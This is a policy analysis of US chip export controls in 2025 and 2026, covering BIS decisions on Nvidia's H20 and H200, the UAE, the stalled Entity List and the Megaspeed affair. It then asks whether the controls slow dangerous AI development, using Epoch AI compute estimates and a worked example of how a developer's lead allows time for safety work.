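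Consultation with exporters is legitimate and often necessary, because companies know things about their products that officials don't. It should leave a public record, give every company the same chance to speak, and sometimes end in refusal. The bureau's 2023 reply explaining why it would not grant companies the six-month delay they wanted is a good example.

A company can also persuade the President, who then directs the agency, which is roughly what happened with Nvidia's H20 chip. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules at BIS would not prevent this.

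### The H20 and a share of the revenue

Nvidia sold the H20 chip in China because US export controls barred it from selling its better ones there. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in 2025, then reversed the decision that summer, letting Nvidia and its rival AMD sell their weaker AI chips to China if they gave the US government 15% of the revenue.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made the case for chip sales to China directly to President Trump. At a press conference on 11 August 2025, Trump called the H20 "obsolete". Two analysts told The Wire China that this sounded a lot like Nvidia's private talking points. Asked about a more powerful chip, Trump said that Huang was probably "coming to see me again about that". Liza Tobin, who had worked on China at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, was among the opponents of the sales. She thought they would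 carry China through its shortage of chips until it could make its own.

BIS issued the licences after the President made the decision. No regulation set out the 15% share, and Nvidia's finance chief told investors that the company could ship some licensed chips without paying it. The 2018 act bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application, so such an arrangement would be awkward to write into a rule.

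An administration official defended the episode by noting that the Biden administration had never required a licence for the H20, so the chip was still more tightly controlled than before. That is true, but it does not explain why the Trump administration considered the chip too dangerous to sell in the spring and later allowed sales for a fee.

### The H200 rule

The bureau's H200 rule followed the same pattern more formally. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and similar chips. BIS published the rule on 13 January 2026 and, in its *News and Updates* announcement, presented it as following from the President's decision. This time the government would collect 25%, as a tariff.

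*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Huang had largely convinced Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China weaker chips is good for national security because it keeps China dependent on American technology and discourages it from developing alternatives. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler made a similar case when the rule came out, saying the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

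The officials who wrote the rule added conditions that Nvidia would not have chosen, including independent testing in the United States and a limit on Chinese sales relative to American ones. According to Roll Call, Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that no H200 had been sold to China by late April 2026, more than four months after Trump's announcement. The delay could have come from Chinese buyers or their government as well as from BIS, but a bureau devoted to Nvidia's interests would probably have tried to move faster.

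In 2023, Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, made a similar proposal to let Nvidia sell China a chip roughly as good as the A800, the modified chip that BIS was about to ban. The other three departments and the White House refused, one person told The Wire China. Commerce was the most lenient department then too, but the others could outvote it because the White House agreed with them. By the time of the H200 decision, the White House wanted the sales, and Trump had closed the National Security Council office that had coordinated much of the chip policy.

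### The United Arab Emirates

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) into one of its most trusted groups of countries and, in the same notice, approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, including its support for a recent operation, and an AI cooperation framework from May 2025. Under that framework the UAE had promised to match its own AI investments with investments in American data centres.

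The UAE wanted the chips, and the White House wanted an ally and the investment. American chip makers gained customers, but the trade and defence bargain between the two governments is enough to explain the decision. BIS used its formal authority to carry out an agreement that the administration had signed 14 months earlier.

Senator Elizabeth Warren suspected a third motive. In the same July letter in which she complained about slow licensing, Warren objected that the change let the Emirati AI company G42 receive chips without a licence, despite reported concerns about diversion to China. She noted that UAE officials and entities had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. Warren did not show that the investments had influenced the decision. If they had, that would be corruption, and more staff at the bureau or better policy arguments would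 not fix it.

The change also has a practical drawback for safety advocates, because companies with this approval no longer file the licence applications that show BIS where large clusters are.

### The Entity List stops growing

From 2018 to 2024, BIS added companies to its Entity List every 35 days on average, with more than 460 new entries in each of 2022 and 2023. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) reports that, as of 26 June 2026, BIS had added none since 9 October 2025, a gap of more than eight months. At the earlier pace, BIS would have made about seven rounds of additions in that time.

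The list loses value quickly when it stops growing, because smugglers and front companies change their names. Koren and Spicher cite Tenco, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. BIS had to amend the entry in 2022 and again in 2024 as the company renamed itself.

An interagency committee had approved more than 100 companies for the bureau's blacklist, but Commerce had not published their names, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*. The companies included the AI developer DeepSeek and China's leading memory chip maker, CXMT. At least 75 of them worked in advanced chips, chip-making equipment or AI models. Officials had also identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

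The timing suggests that diplomacy held up the listings. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce at Busan in late October 2025, and Commerce then paused export control actions affecting China, including the rule on companies partly owned by listed firms. The candidates for listing also included makers of military robot dogs and suppliers of parts for Russian drones, in which American chip companies have little interest. Some American suppliers would even have benefited from the listings, since they may not know that a small Chinese customer works for an army.

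BIS continued to remove names from the Entity List. On 10 November 2025 it removed one Chinese entity and six aliases of another, after a review and promises of better compliance (KPMG, *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List*, 2025). One removal proves little, but it shows that the committee's decisions could be published when they did not annoy China.

Accounts differ on who was responsible for the halt in listing Chinese companies. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Kessler had avoided listing them since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions. Warren cited a press report that the Trump administration had blocked BIS from listing them. Kessler may have been following orders, or guessing what his superiors wanted. BIS replied that it uses "many policy and enforcement tools" every day, but did not directly explain the halt.

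The episode exposed a weakness in the process. Several departments choose the companies, but their decision takes effect only when Commerce publishes it, so Commerce can block it by not publishing.

### The guidance that Commerce dropped

In June 2026, Politico reported that Commerce had abandoned tighter guidance on China for chip makers. Senator Warren cited the report a month later as one of several signs that BIS was creating loopholes, but she did not say who abandoned the guidance or why. Chip makers presumably didn't want it, and neither did anyone trying to protect the truce with China, but Commerce may also have abandoned it because the draft was bad. Without the draft or a record of who lobbied against it, it is unclear which of these reasons explains the decision.

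Weeks earlier, BIS had published guidance confirming that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences for advanced chips, so the administration was still accepting some measures that tightened controls on China.

### Megaspeed and the Huang affair

The best evidence about who controls the bureau is its handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over possible chip diversion. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 it emerged that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed and whom the US government suspects of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He disputes that she was one, according to *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026).

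Caputo and Curi relied on six senior sources, some of whom had heard the discussions. Their account is one-sided, because most of the people it describes favourably were Lutnick's opponents. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick, and would not immediately comment on the rest.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Officials see a classified memo about the two Huangs. Trump approves action against suspected diversion, and Lutnick and Kessler resist it |
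| August | Trump approves action again |
| 5 November | Lutnick argues against the controls in the Oval Office, and Trump approves them for a third time |
| 12 November | Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia |
| 16 November | BIS releases its rule on rented computing power, and Trump leaves for Asia, expecting to meet Xi |
| 23 November | BIS adds Megaspeed to the Entity List, and Nvidia reinstates Huang |
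| 17 December | Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee |

At the Oval Office meeting, Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer all wanted the controls. Trump called Elon Musk, who agreed with the four. Trump said, "Let's get it done." Outside the room, Lutnick offered to develop some options and come back.

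A week later, Bessent told CNBC that four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). On 23 November, Commerce barred Megaspeed from buying American chips (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*), about six months after Trump's first reported approval. In June, by contrast, Lutnick had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models with a single letter and no interagency review.

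Several things suggest that Commerce was protecting Nvidia. Nvidia sells more chips when controls are loose, Lutnick had accepted Huang's arguments about China, and he resisted a decision that the President had made more than once. But Nvidia had itself stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so keeping Megaspeed off the list did little for Nvidia's sales, though wider curbs might have cost it a lot.

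The diplomatic explanation fits better. Lutnick's stated objection was about a trade war. On 16 November, Trump told reporters that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, adding, "I understand both sides of it", according to ABC News. One official also told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had earlier met Trump privately to change his mind. If Trump did waver between meetings, his indecision explains some of what looked like defiance.

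### Who wrote the November rule

BIS announced that its rule on rented computing power was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies often credit others for their help, but they seldom say that someone else wrote their regulation. Lutnick had argued against new controls only eleven days earlier, so the wording seems meant to distance the Commerce Department from a rule it did not want. It could also have been meant to tell China who was responsible. BIS has not explained the wording.

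Eleven days is too short to write a rule this complicated from scratch, so the Treasury or the Council had probably been working on a draft for some time. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. Officials had pressed for controls since May, so the scandal may not have changed what they wanted, but it made further delay politically very damaging for Commerce.

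The episode suggests that the bureau has legal authority over chip rules but no longer has the power to decide them. Other departments can write a chip rule, and the President can approve it, but only Commerce can issue one under the 2018 act, so the Commerce Secretary can delay it. The bureau's experts still have little say, because the Secretary can ignore them when he delays and the Treasury can bypass them when he gives in.

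The rule's timing also suggests that trade talks do not always block new controls. Trump let the rule go out even though he expected to see Xi within days. Diplomacy had delayed it for months, but a public scandal and four determined cabinet officials were enough to end the delay.

### Evidence against capture

The bureau has fined large companies heavily, including Cadence, Bosch and Applied Materials. Applied Materials had lobbied against the 2022 controls through the same consulting firm as its competitors KLA and Lam Research, and one person familiar with their talks with the administration thought the companies had handled them well. Applied Materials still paid $252 million, twice the value of its illegal shipments and the most the law allows.

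These cases are not conclusive, because they concern old shipments and career investigators build such cases over years, mostly out of the Secretary's sight. None of the three penalties was against Nvidia, the company with the best access to the President.

The industry's complaints are also evidence against capture, since an agency that served chip makers as a group would be unlikely to leave them waiting for licenses. The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote to Commerce that slow licensing was hurting American competitiveness, and billions of dollars of exports, including some for allies, were waiting for approval. White House spokesman Kush Desai defended the bureau by saying that the days of "rubberstamping" were over.

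However, delay can make private influence more valuable. Several people said in the Bloomberg article carried by Transport Topics that when companies complained to Kessler, he told them to call him to get a licence approved. Lutnick also often demanded the final word, though a person familiar with the bureau denied this. If ordinary applications wait for months, being able to phone the under secretary is a big advantage, and large companies are more likely to get through. The bureau could then favour a few firms even while frustrating most of the industry.

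### Developers who want strict controls

American AI developers also have money at stake. They compete with DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories, so they benefit when those laboratories can't get chips. They buy the same chips, so fewer Chinese orders mean more supply for them. The January 2026 rule protects that supply by forbidding Chinese orders that delay American ones.

Anthropic has long supported strict chip controls, and in 2026 it accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of illicitly extracting abilities from its Claude models. OpenAI gave lawmakers a similar warning about DeepSeek. Musk, whom Trump consulted before approving the November controls, also has an AI company that competes with Chinese ones. The developers' warnings may be correct, and the State Department has accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military. But advocates who discount Nvidia's national security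 claims because Nvidia profits from them should be equally cautious about the developers' claims. Advocates who rely on these companies as allies should also expect them to lose interest in proposals to restrict American developers.

### What Congress can do

Congress has pressed the administration harder on chips than on almost any other part of AI policy, with pressure from both parties. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a group of export control bills, some on advanced chips. Besides the Senate bills on reviewing licences and tracking chips, senators have proposed making allies such as Japan and the Netherlands match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chip makers.

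Republicans were willing to challenge the White House over Lutnick's testimony. Lutnick had agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, then withdrew. According to EconoTimes' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Agrees to Testify Over Nvidia’s China-Related Chips* (2026), the White House had told him not to attend. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, called the refusal "troubling and potentially telling" and threatened to compel him to testify. ChinaTechNews' *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Scott also ordered documents about Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro to be preserved. The White House gave way within a day, and the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) confirmed a public hearing on 17 December.

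Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Warren is in line to lead the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. As chair she could hold hearings and the committee could issue subpoenas, whereas in the minority she could write letters and ask for documents by August. Democrats could also attach conditions to the bureau's budget, which the President would find harder to veto than a separate bill.

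Congress could fix some of the weaknesses in the process with fairly modest laws. A law requiring Commerce to publish the Entity List committee's decisions within 30 days would stop it from blocking them by leaving them unpublished. If such a law had been in force in 2025, more than 100 companies might already have been added to the list. A President could still tell the departments not to approve a listing in the first place, but he would have to persuade several departments instead of only Commerce. Congress could also require public notice of any revenue-sharing deal with an exporter.

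None of this would make Congress a reliable ally on safety, because its members mostly want to keep chips from China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule because it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). Congress could therefore make the bureau much better at denying chips to China without giving it any interest in what American developers build.

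### Whom to persuade

Outsiders have shaped chip policy before, mostly from government posts above the bureau. Around 2020, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology urged the United States and its allies, in a series of reports, to control chips and chip-making equipment. A congressional commission on AI and national security made similar recommendations in 2021. By then several of the people involved, including Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan, had joined the Biden administration, mainly on the National Security Council and in the White House science office. Former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the October 2022 controls and brought the departments together to support them. BIS then turned the plan into rules.

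That route was fast but easily disrupted. Trump dismissed the Council's senior director for technology in April 2025 and later closed the directorate. A former official compared the result to building a nonproliferation regime "with no physicists". Yet the Council helped write the November 2026 rule, so it can regain influence quickly when the President's advisers want it to.

Winning over every licensing officer at BIS in 2025 would probably not have changed any of the decisions on the H20, the H200, the UAE or the Entity List, because career staff did not make them. On the Entity List, the experts had already recommended action. The President and a few senior officials, currently mainly in the Treasury, the National Security Council and Commerce, decide whether a control exists, though whether it survives depends more on Congress.

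The bureau's staff matter most once someone has decided to write a rule. Thea Kendler, who ran Export Administration under Biden, said that drawing the line between what to control and what to leave alone was "a fraught process", and that her office had to keep updating it as new information came in. Advocates with technical knowledge can help draw that line, and they can comment publicly on the November rule until 19 January 2027. They might suggest, for instance, that data centres report all their largest customers, not only the Chinese ones.

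Someone senior would still have to want that suggestion adopted. Lutnick's opponents in the Oval Office wanted to keep Nvidia's chips out of China, and Lutnick wanted to avoid a trade war. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at the meeting mentioned the danger of a model escaping its developers' control.

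## Whether chip controls slow dangerous AI development

Even if the President wants a chip control, Commerce issues it, and the bureau has the staff to enforce it, the control might not slow dangerous AI development. It could slow development in at least three senses. It could delay Chinese developers, delay whoever is first in the world to build a system with some dangerous ability (such as attacking power grids without human help), or reduce the world's total AI computing power.

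Export controls have probably set Chinese developers back by some months, but they have barely changed the world's total AI computing power. They may even have brought the first dangerous system slightly nearer, because chips that China cannot buy tend to go to American companies that are already ahead.

### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called the embargo on high-end chips his company's main constraint. Anthropic quoted him in support of the AI Diffusion Rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Liang also estimated that Chinese companies needed twice as much computing power as American ones to get the same results, and perhaps four times as much counting their less efficient use of data. That estimate is about engineering more than chip supply, but a company that needs more chips for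 the same result is hurt more by a shortage.

After BIS issued its November 2026 rule on rented computing power, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects a gap of a year or more between major releases if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. The gap is usually about six months. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had hoped to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

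Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, according to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), which draws on The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Those chips were vital to training its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026. Moonshot has since scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. A researcher at another Chinese company said that he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training altogether.

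Most of these sources are anonymous, and they may exaggerate the damage to win sympathy or play it down to reassure investors. The cancelled deal is better evidence, because Moonshot gave up chips it had planned to pay for.

### How much computing power each side has

Counts of chips also show the shortage. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. A separate Epoch AI estimate, which counts chips by owner and excludes smuggled chips, found that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. That was a smaller share than before and less than any single top American cloud company held. Smuggled chips may make up a third of what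 China has.

American companies have increased the computing power of their largest training runs about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI figures that Anthropic cited. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 15 months, so one might expect a sevenfold difference in computing power to leave Chinese models about 15 months behind. In most measurements, they trail by about half that.

Anthropic used the same figures to argue that the controls work. Between 2019 and 2021, Chinese training runs were on course to match American ones, but since late 2021 they have grown threefold a year while American ones have grown fivefold. BIS issued its first big chip rule in October 2022, most of a year after the slowdown began, so the controls may have prolonged the slowdown but can't have started it. Epoch AI also rated its estimate for at least one of the Chinese models as speculative.

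Chinese factories can't yet make up the shortfall. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the share could fall to around 1% by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

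The reasons lie mostly in manufacturing. Anthropic reported that only 20% of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were free of defects, and that this share had not improved between 2020 and 2025. The newer 910C performed about half as many operations per watt as Nvidia's GB200. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants to keep the best chips from China, attributes the bottleneck to American and allied controls on chip-making equipment. These controls get less attention than the rules on finished chips, but they are probably the most effective part of the bureau's work, because nobody can smuggle a whole supply chain, whereas finished chips have reached China in large numbers despite the rules.

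### Rented chips and distillation

Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage by using American technology in other ways, such as renting chips abroad. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) describes Chinese firms as the dominant customers in South-East Asia's rental market. Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of smuggling excluded this use of foreign data centres, which was generally legal at the time. Comparing only the chips inside the two countries therefore understates what Chinese developers could use.

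The other way is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a more capable model and trains its own model on the answers. This saves the developer some of the computing power and experiments that the original model needed. The developer needs only an account with an American company, not smuggled chips.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively. Parekh reports that, according to Chinese researchers, the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Before the November rule took effect, one person familiar with GLM-5.5 blamed such safeguards for part of its delay. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that if distillation became impossible, the gap between the best American and Chinese models could widen from three to six months to nine months.

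BIS can take little credit for the crackdown on distillation. American companies are enforcing their own terms of service, and the bureau's chip rules don't cover distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the crackdown and the November rule each contributed, because they came within weeks of each other.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI range from almost nothing to more than a year. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%.

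These percentages depend heavily on which tests the analysts use. In April 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had seen. On a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An average weighted towards tests on which every good model scores near the maximum will show a small gap.

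In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, added harder tasks and more private questions to its index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") (祁, 2026). It scored 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. 祁, who works in AI in China, thought the new tests were fairer because they are closer to real software and research work.

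Measuring the gap in months avoids some of the trouble with percentages. CAISI (2026) treated AI models like students sitting an exam. It gave each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the chance of success rises with the difference between them:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

One evaluation estimated scores from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. The lines were about eight months apart. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of only two months.

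Epoch AI, using an index of many tests, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains one reason such figures vary. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. Comparing it with the American model just above it biases the estimate in one direction, and comparing it with the one just below biases it in the other. An analyst can instead fit smooth lines, as CAISI did.

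The best available estimate is that released Chinese models are seven or eight months behind American ones. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without four years of chip controls. But Chinese training runs were catching up before the slowdown, and Chinese AI companies keep naming chips as their main problem, so the controls have probably kept the gap from shrinking. A reasonable guess at their effect is several months, and the evidence doesn't support a guess of several years.

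### Whether the delayed developers are dangerous

A delay matters for safety only if the delayed systems could do harm. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had trained partly on rented American chips. Given 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the best models worked out how to take full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

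Kimi K3 was still a capable attacker. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company would have been a harder target. But Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days, after which anyone could download them and remove its safeguards.

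The clearest safety benefit of delaying Chinese developers is more time for defenders. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. During that time, companies can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before people can exploit them with a downloaded model. A control that adds two months to the gap gives defenders that much more time. This benefit doesn't depend on what the leading developer does, though American companies also publish weights, and BIS doesn't stop them.

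### Why the world's total barely falls

Chip controls do little for advocates who think the world is building AI too fast, whoever builds it, and who therefore want fewer chips overall. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, which Epoch AI attributes to a surge after ChatGPT appeared. Some evidence suggests that growth has slowed further since then, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

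Eliminating every AI chip in China would set global AI computing power back by only about six weeks, because China holds 10% of the total and the total grows 2.5-fold each year.

When BIS blocks a Chinese order, the next customer in the queue gets the chips sooner, an effect economists call displacement. This happens because demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* notes, so the number sold depends mainly on how many the factories can make. The bureau's January 2026 rule includes a protection for American orders that would be pointless if chips were plentiful.

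Within days of the November rule, data centres in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers began looking for American ones. The head of Liquid Compute, which tracks rental prices, said that they were "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). The hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November (The Business Times, 2026, *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*). A drop of that size could have other causes, but it is what one would expect if Chinese customers left and the chips stayed on the market.

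Nvidia also told partners in South-East Asia that it was temporarily suspending chip shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Nvidia can sell those chips elsewhere.

Controls could reduce total chip production in a few ways, though none of these effects is large at the moment. Controls on chip-making equipment stop Chinese factories from making chips that nobody else makes in their place. Suppose that without those controls Huawei would have made five times as much computing power in 2026, or about 20% of Nvidia's output. The missing chips would then equal about two months of growth in the market. Controls on chip sales would also cut production if demand fell below what factories could make, because other buyers would not replace the Chinese orders. Over many years, lower sales might discourage chip makers from building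 factories.

Displacement can also speed up the leading developers, though by less than if they received all the freed chips. Epoch AI points out that the top AI laboratories don't use most of the world's AI computing power. Many of the freed chips will be used to recommend videos or run business software. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories' share to rise considerably within a few years, which would make a chip denied to China more likely to end up training a frontier model.

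### An example with two developers

Suppose that without export controls, an American developer, A, would reach some dangerous capability in month 24 and a Chinese developer, B, would reach it in month 32. With controls, B has fewer chips and reaches it in month 38. A buys some of the chips B would have bought, and so reaches it in month 23.

| | A arrives | B arrives | First arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
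| No controls | Month 24 | Month 32 | Month 24 |
| No controls, A spends 10 months on safety | Month 34 | Month 32 | Month 32, by B |
| Controls | Month 23 | Month 38 | Month 23 |
| Controls, A spends 10 months on safety | Month 33 | Month 38 | Month 33 |

The one-month gain for A is invented but plausible. If all of China's 10% share of computing power moved to the United States, the American total would rise by about 14%, which equals roughly one month of growth at a fivefold annual rate.

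Controls delay B by six months, but if A continues at full speed, the dangerous capability appears a month earlier than it would without them. A's lead also grows from eight months to 15, so A can pause for ten months to test and fix its model and still finish five months ahead of B. Without controls, the same pause would let B finish two months ahead of A, so A would probably not take it.

Let f be the share of its lead that A spends on safety. A arrives in month 24 + 8f without controls and month 23 + 15f with them. Controls therefore delay its arrival only if 7f is greater than 1, meaning A spends more than about a seventh of its lead on safety. This seemingly low threshold depends on the assumption that A spends more time on safety when its lead is longer. If A always spends three months on safety, it arrives in month 27 without controls and month 26 with them, so controls bring the first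 arrival forward by a month.

### The argument for a lead

Scott Alexander makes a version of this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a response to people who oppose safety rules because they might let China win. He estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks amounts to a lead of one to two years.

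Safety rules cost very little by comparison. Recent state bills call for large developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether a model could help with mass-casualty attacks. Alexander estimates that the testing would cost about $25 million, on a training run that might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI laboratories told him that the delay and complexity would cost more, perhaps 1% of a training run, and he adds another 1% for later demands. A 2% loss would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold, which is about four or five days of growth at a fivefold annual rate.

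Export controls matter far more in his account. He cites Institute for Progress projections that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If the government allowed sales of advanced Nvidia chips, the ratio would fall to about two. That fivefold drop equals about a year of growth. BIS has since permitted some sales of the H200. He also cites displacement as an argument for controls, because each chip sold to a rival is one that America can't use.

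On this view, a safety advocate should want the bureau to do its job well, since a large lead lets the leader be cautious with little risk of falling behind. Alexander accepts the idea of a race for the sake of argument, and he shows that the leader could be cautious, not that it will be.

In its 2025 submission, Anthropic gave a different reason for wanting the lead. It predicted that powerful AI might emerge by 2027 and that the first nation to develop it would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". It argued that the gap would compound, so that by 2027 countries stuck with older chips might pay ten times as much to train a model. Anthropic also discussed dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons, but concluded that the United States must keep them out of the wrong hands. It asked for more money for BIS in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), its summary of the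 submission.

Someone can agree with everything in the submission and still want America to develop AI as fast as possible. A company or country that values its lead for the power it confers has a reason not to use that lead for safety, because doing so means giving some of it up.

### Objections to relying on a lead

The lead may be too small to help much. Alexander's estimate of one to two years is based on computing power, but the measured gap between released models is seven or eight months. A real-world counterpart of A with an eight-month lead would be in the situation in the table's first row, where ten months of safety work would put B ahead.

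Better methods can also make up for missing chips. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scores 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, and xAI's Grok 3, released a month later, scores 138.7. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and Grok 3 about 3.5 × 10^26, nearly 90 times as many.

Alexander doubts that Chinese models are especially efficient, and thinks most claims that they are come from miscounting chips. The same index partly supports him, because it shows that American developers can also build capable models with little compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights the company published in August 2025, scored 139.6 after about 4.9 × 10^24 operations. But the argument for a lead is still weak, because if good methods spread in both directions, a company short of chips can copy the leader's methods and catch up much of the way. Export controls slow that catch-up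 only where it depends on chips.

Distillation shortens the lead further, because B can train on the answers of A's model once A releases it. If A keeps the model in-house while it works on safety, B has no answers to train on. This is one reason time spent before release is worth more than time spent afterwards.

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects to Alexander's arithmetic on the grounds that safety rules slow down other employees as well as adding the salaries of the people who carry them out. Its example is Facebook, where roughly 2,000 lawyers among 80,000 employees burden the business far more than their 2.5% share suggests. If compliance slows research by 10% instead of 1%, a leader gives up more of its lead than it expects to. That is a reasonable objection to badly designed rules, but it also weakens the case against chip controls, since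 a company that safety work slows down more needs a bigger lead.

The same essay argues that the value of a lead depends on how AI develops. If AI systems soon start improving themselves quickly, a lead of a few months might decide everything. If abilities grow gradually, such a lead matters much less, and how widely each country uses AI may matter more. The essay also questions Alexander's view that China is content to follow, because the Chinese government has often moved large amounts of money quickly once it decided that a technology was important. Export controls might convince it that AI is important, which bears on whether the controls feed a race.

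### The competitor at home

The example with two developers leaves out the most important competitor. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both score 62, and the best Chinese model scores 47. Anthropic's closest rivals are therefore American, and export controls help all of them get chips.

If there is also a second American developer, C, that would reach the dangerous capability in month 26 without controls and month 25 with them, A's lead over its nearest rival is two months either way. If A stops for ten months under the controls, C gets there first, in month 25. Controls have widened A's lead over B, but A's lead over C now limits how long A can wait. The capability arrives a month earlier than it would without controls, and pausing can delay it by at most two months.

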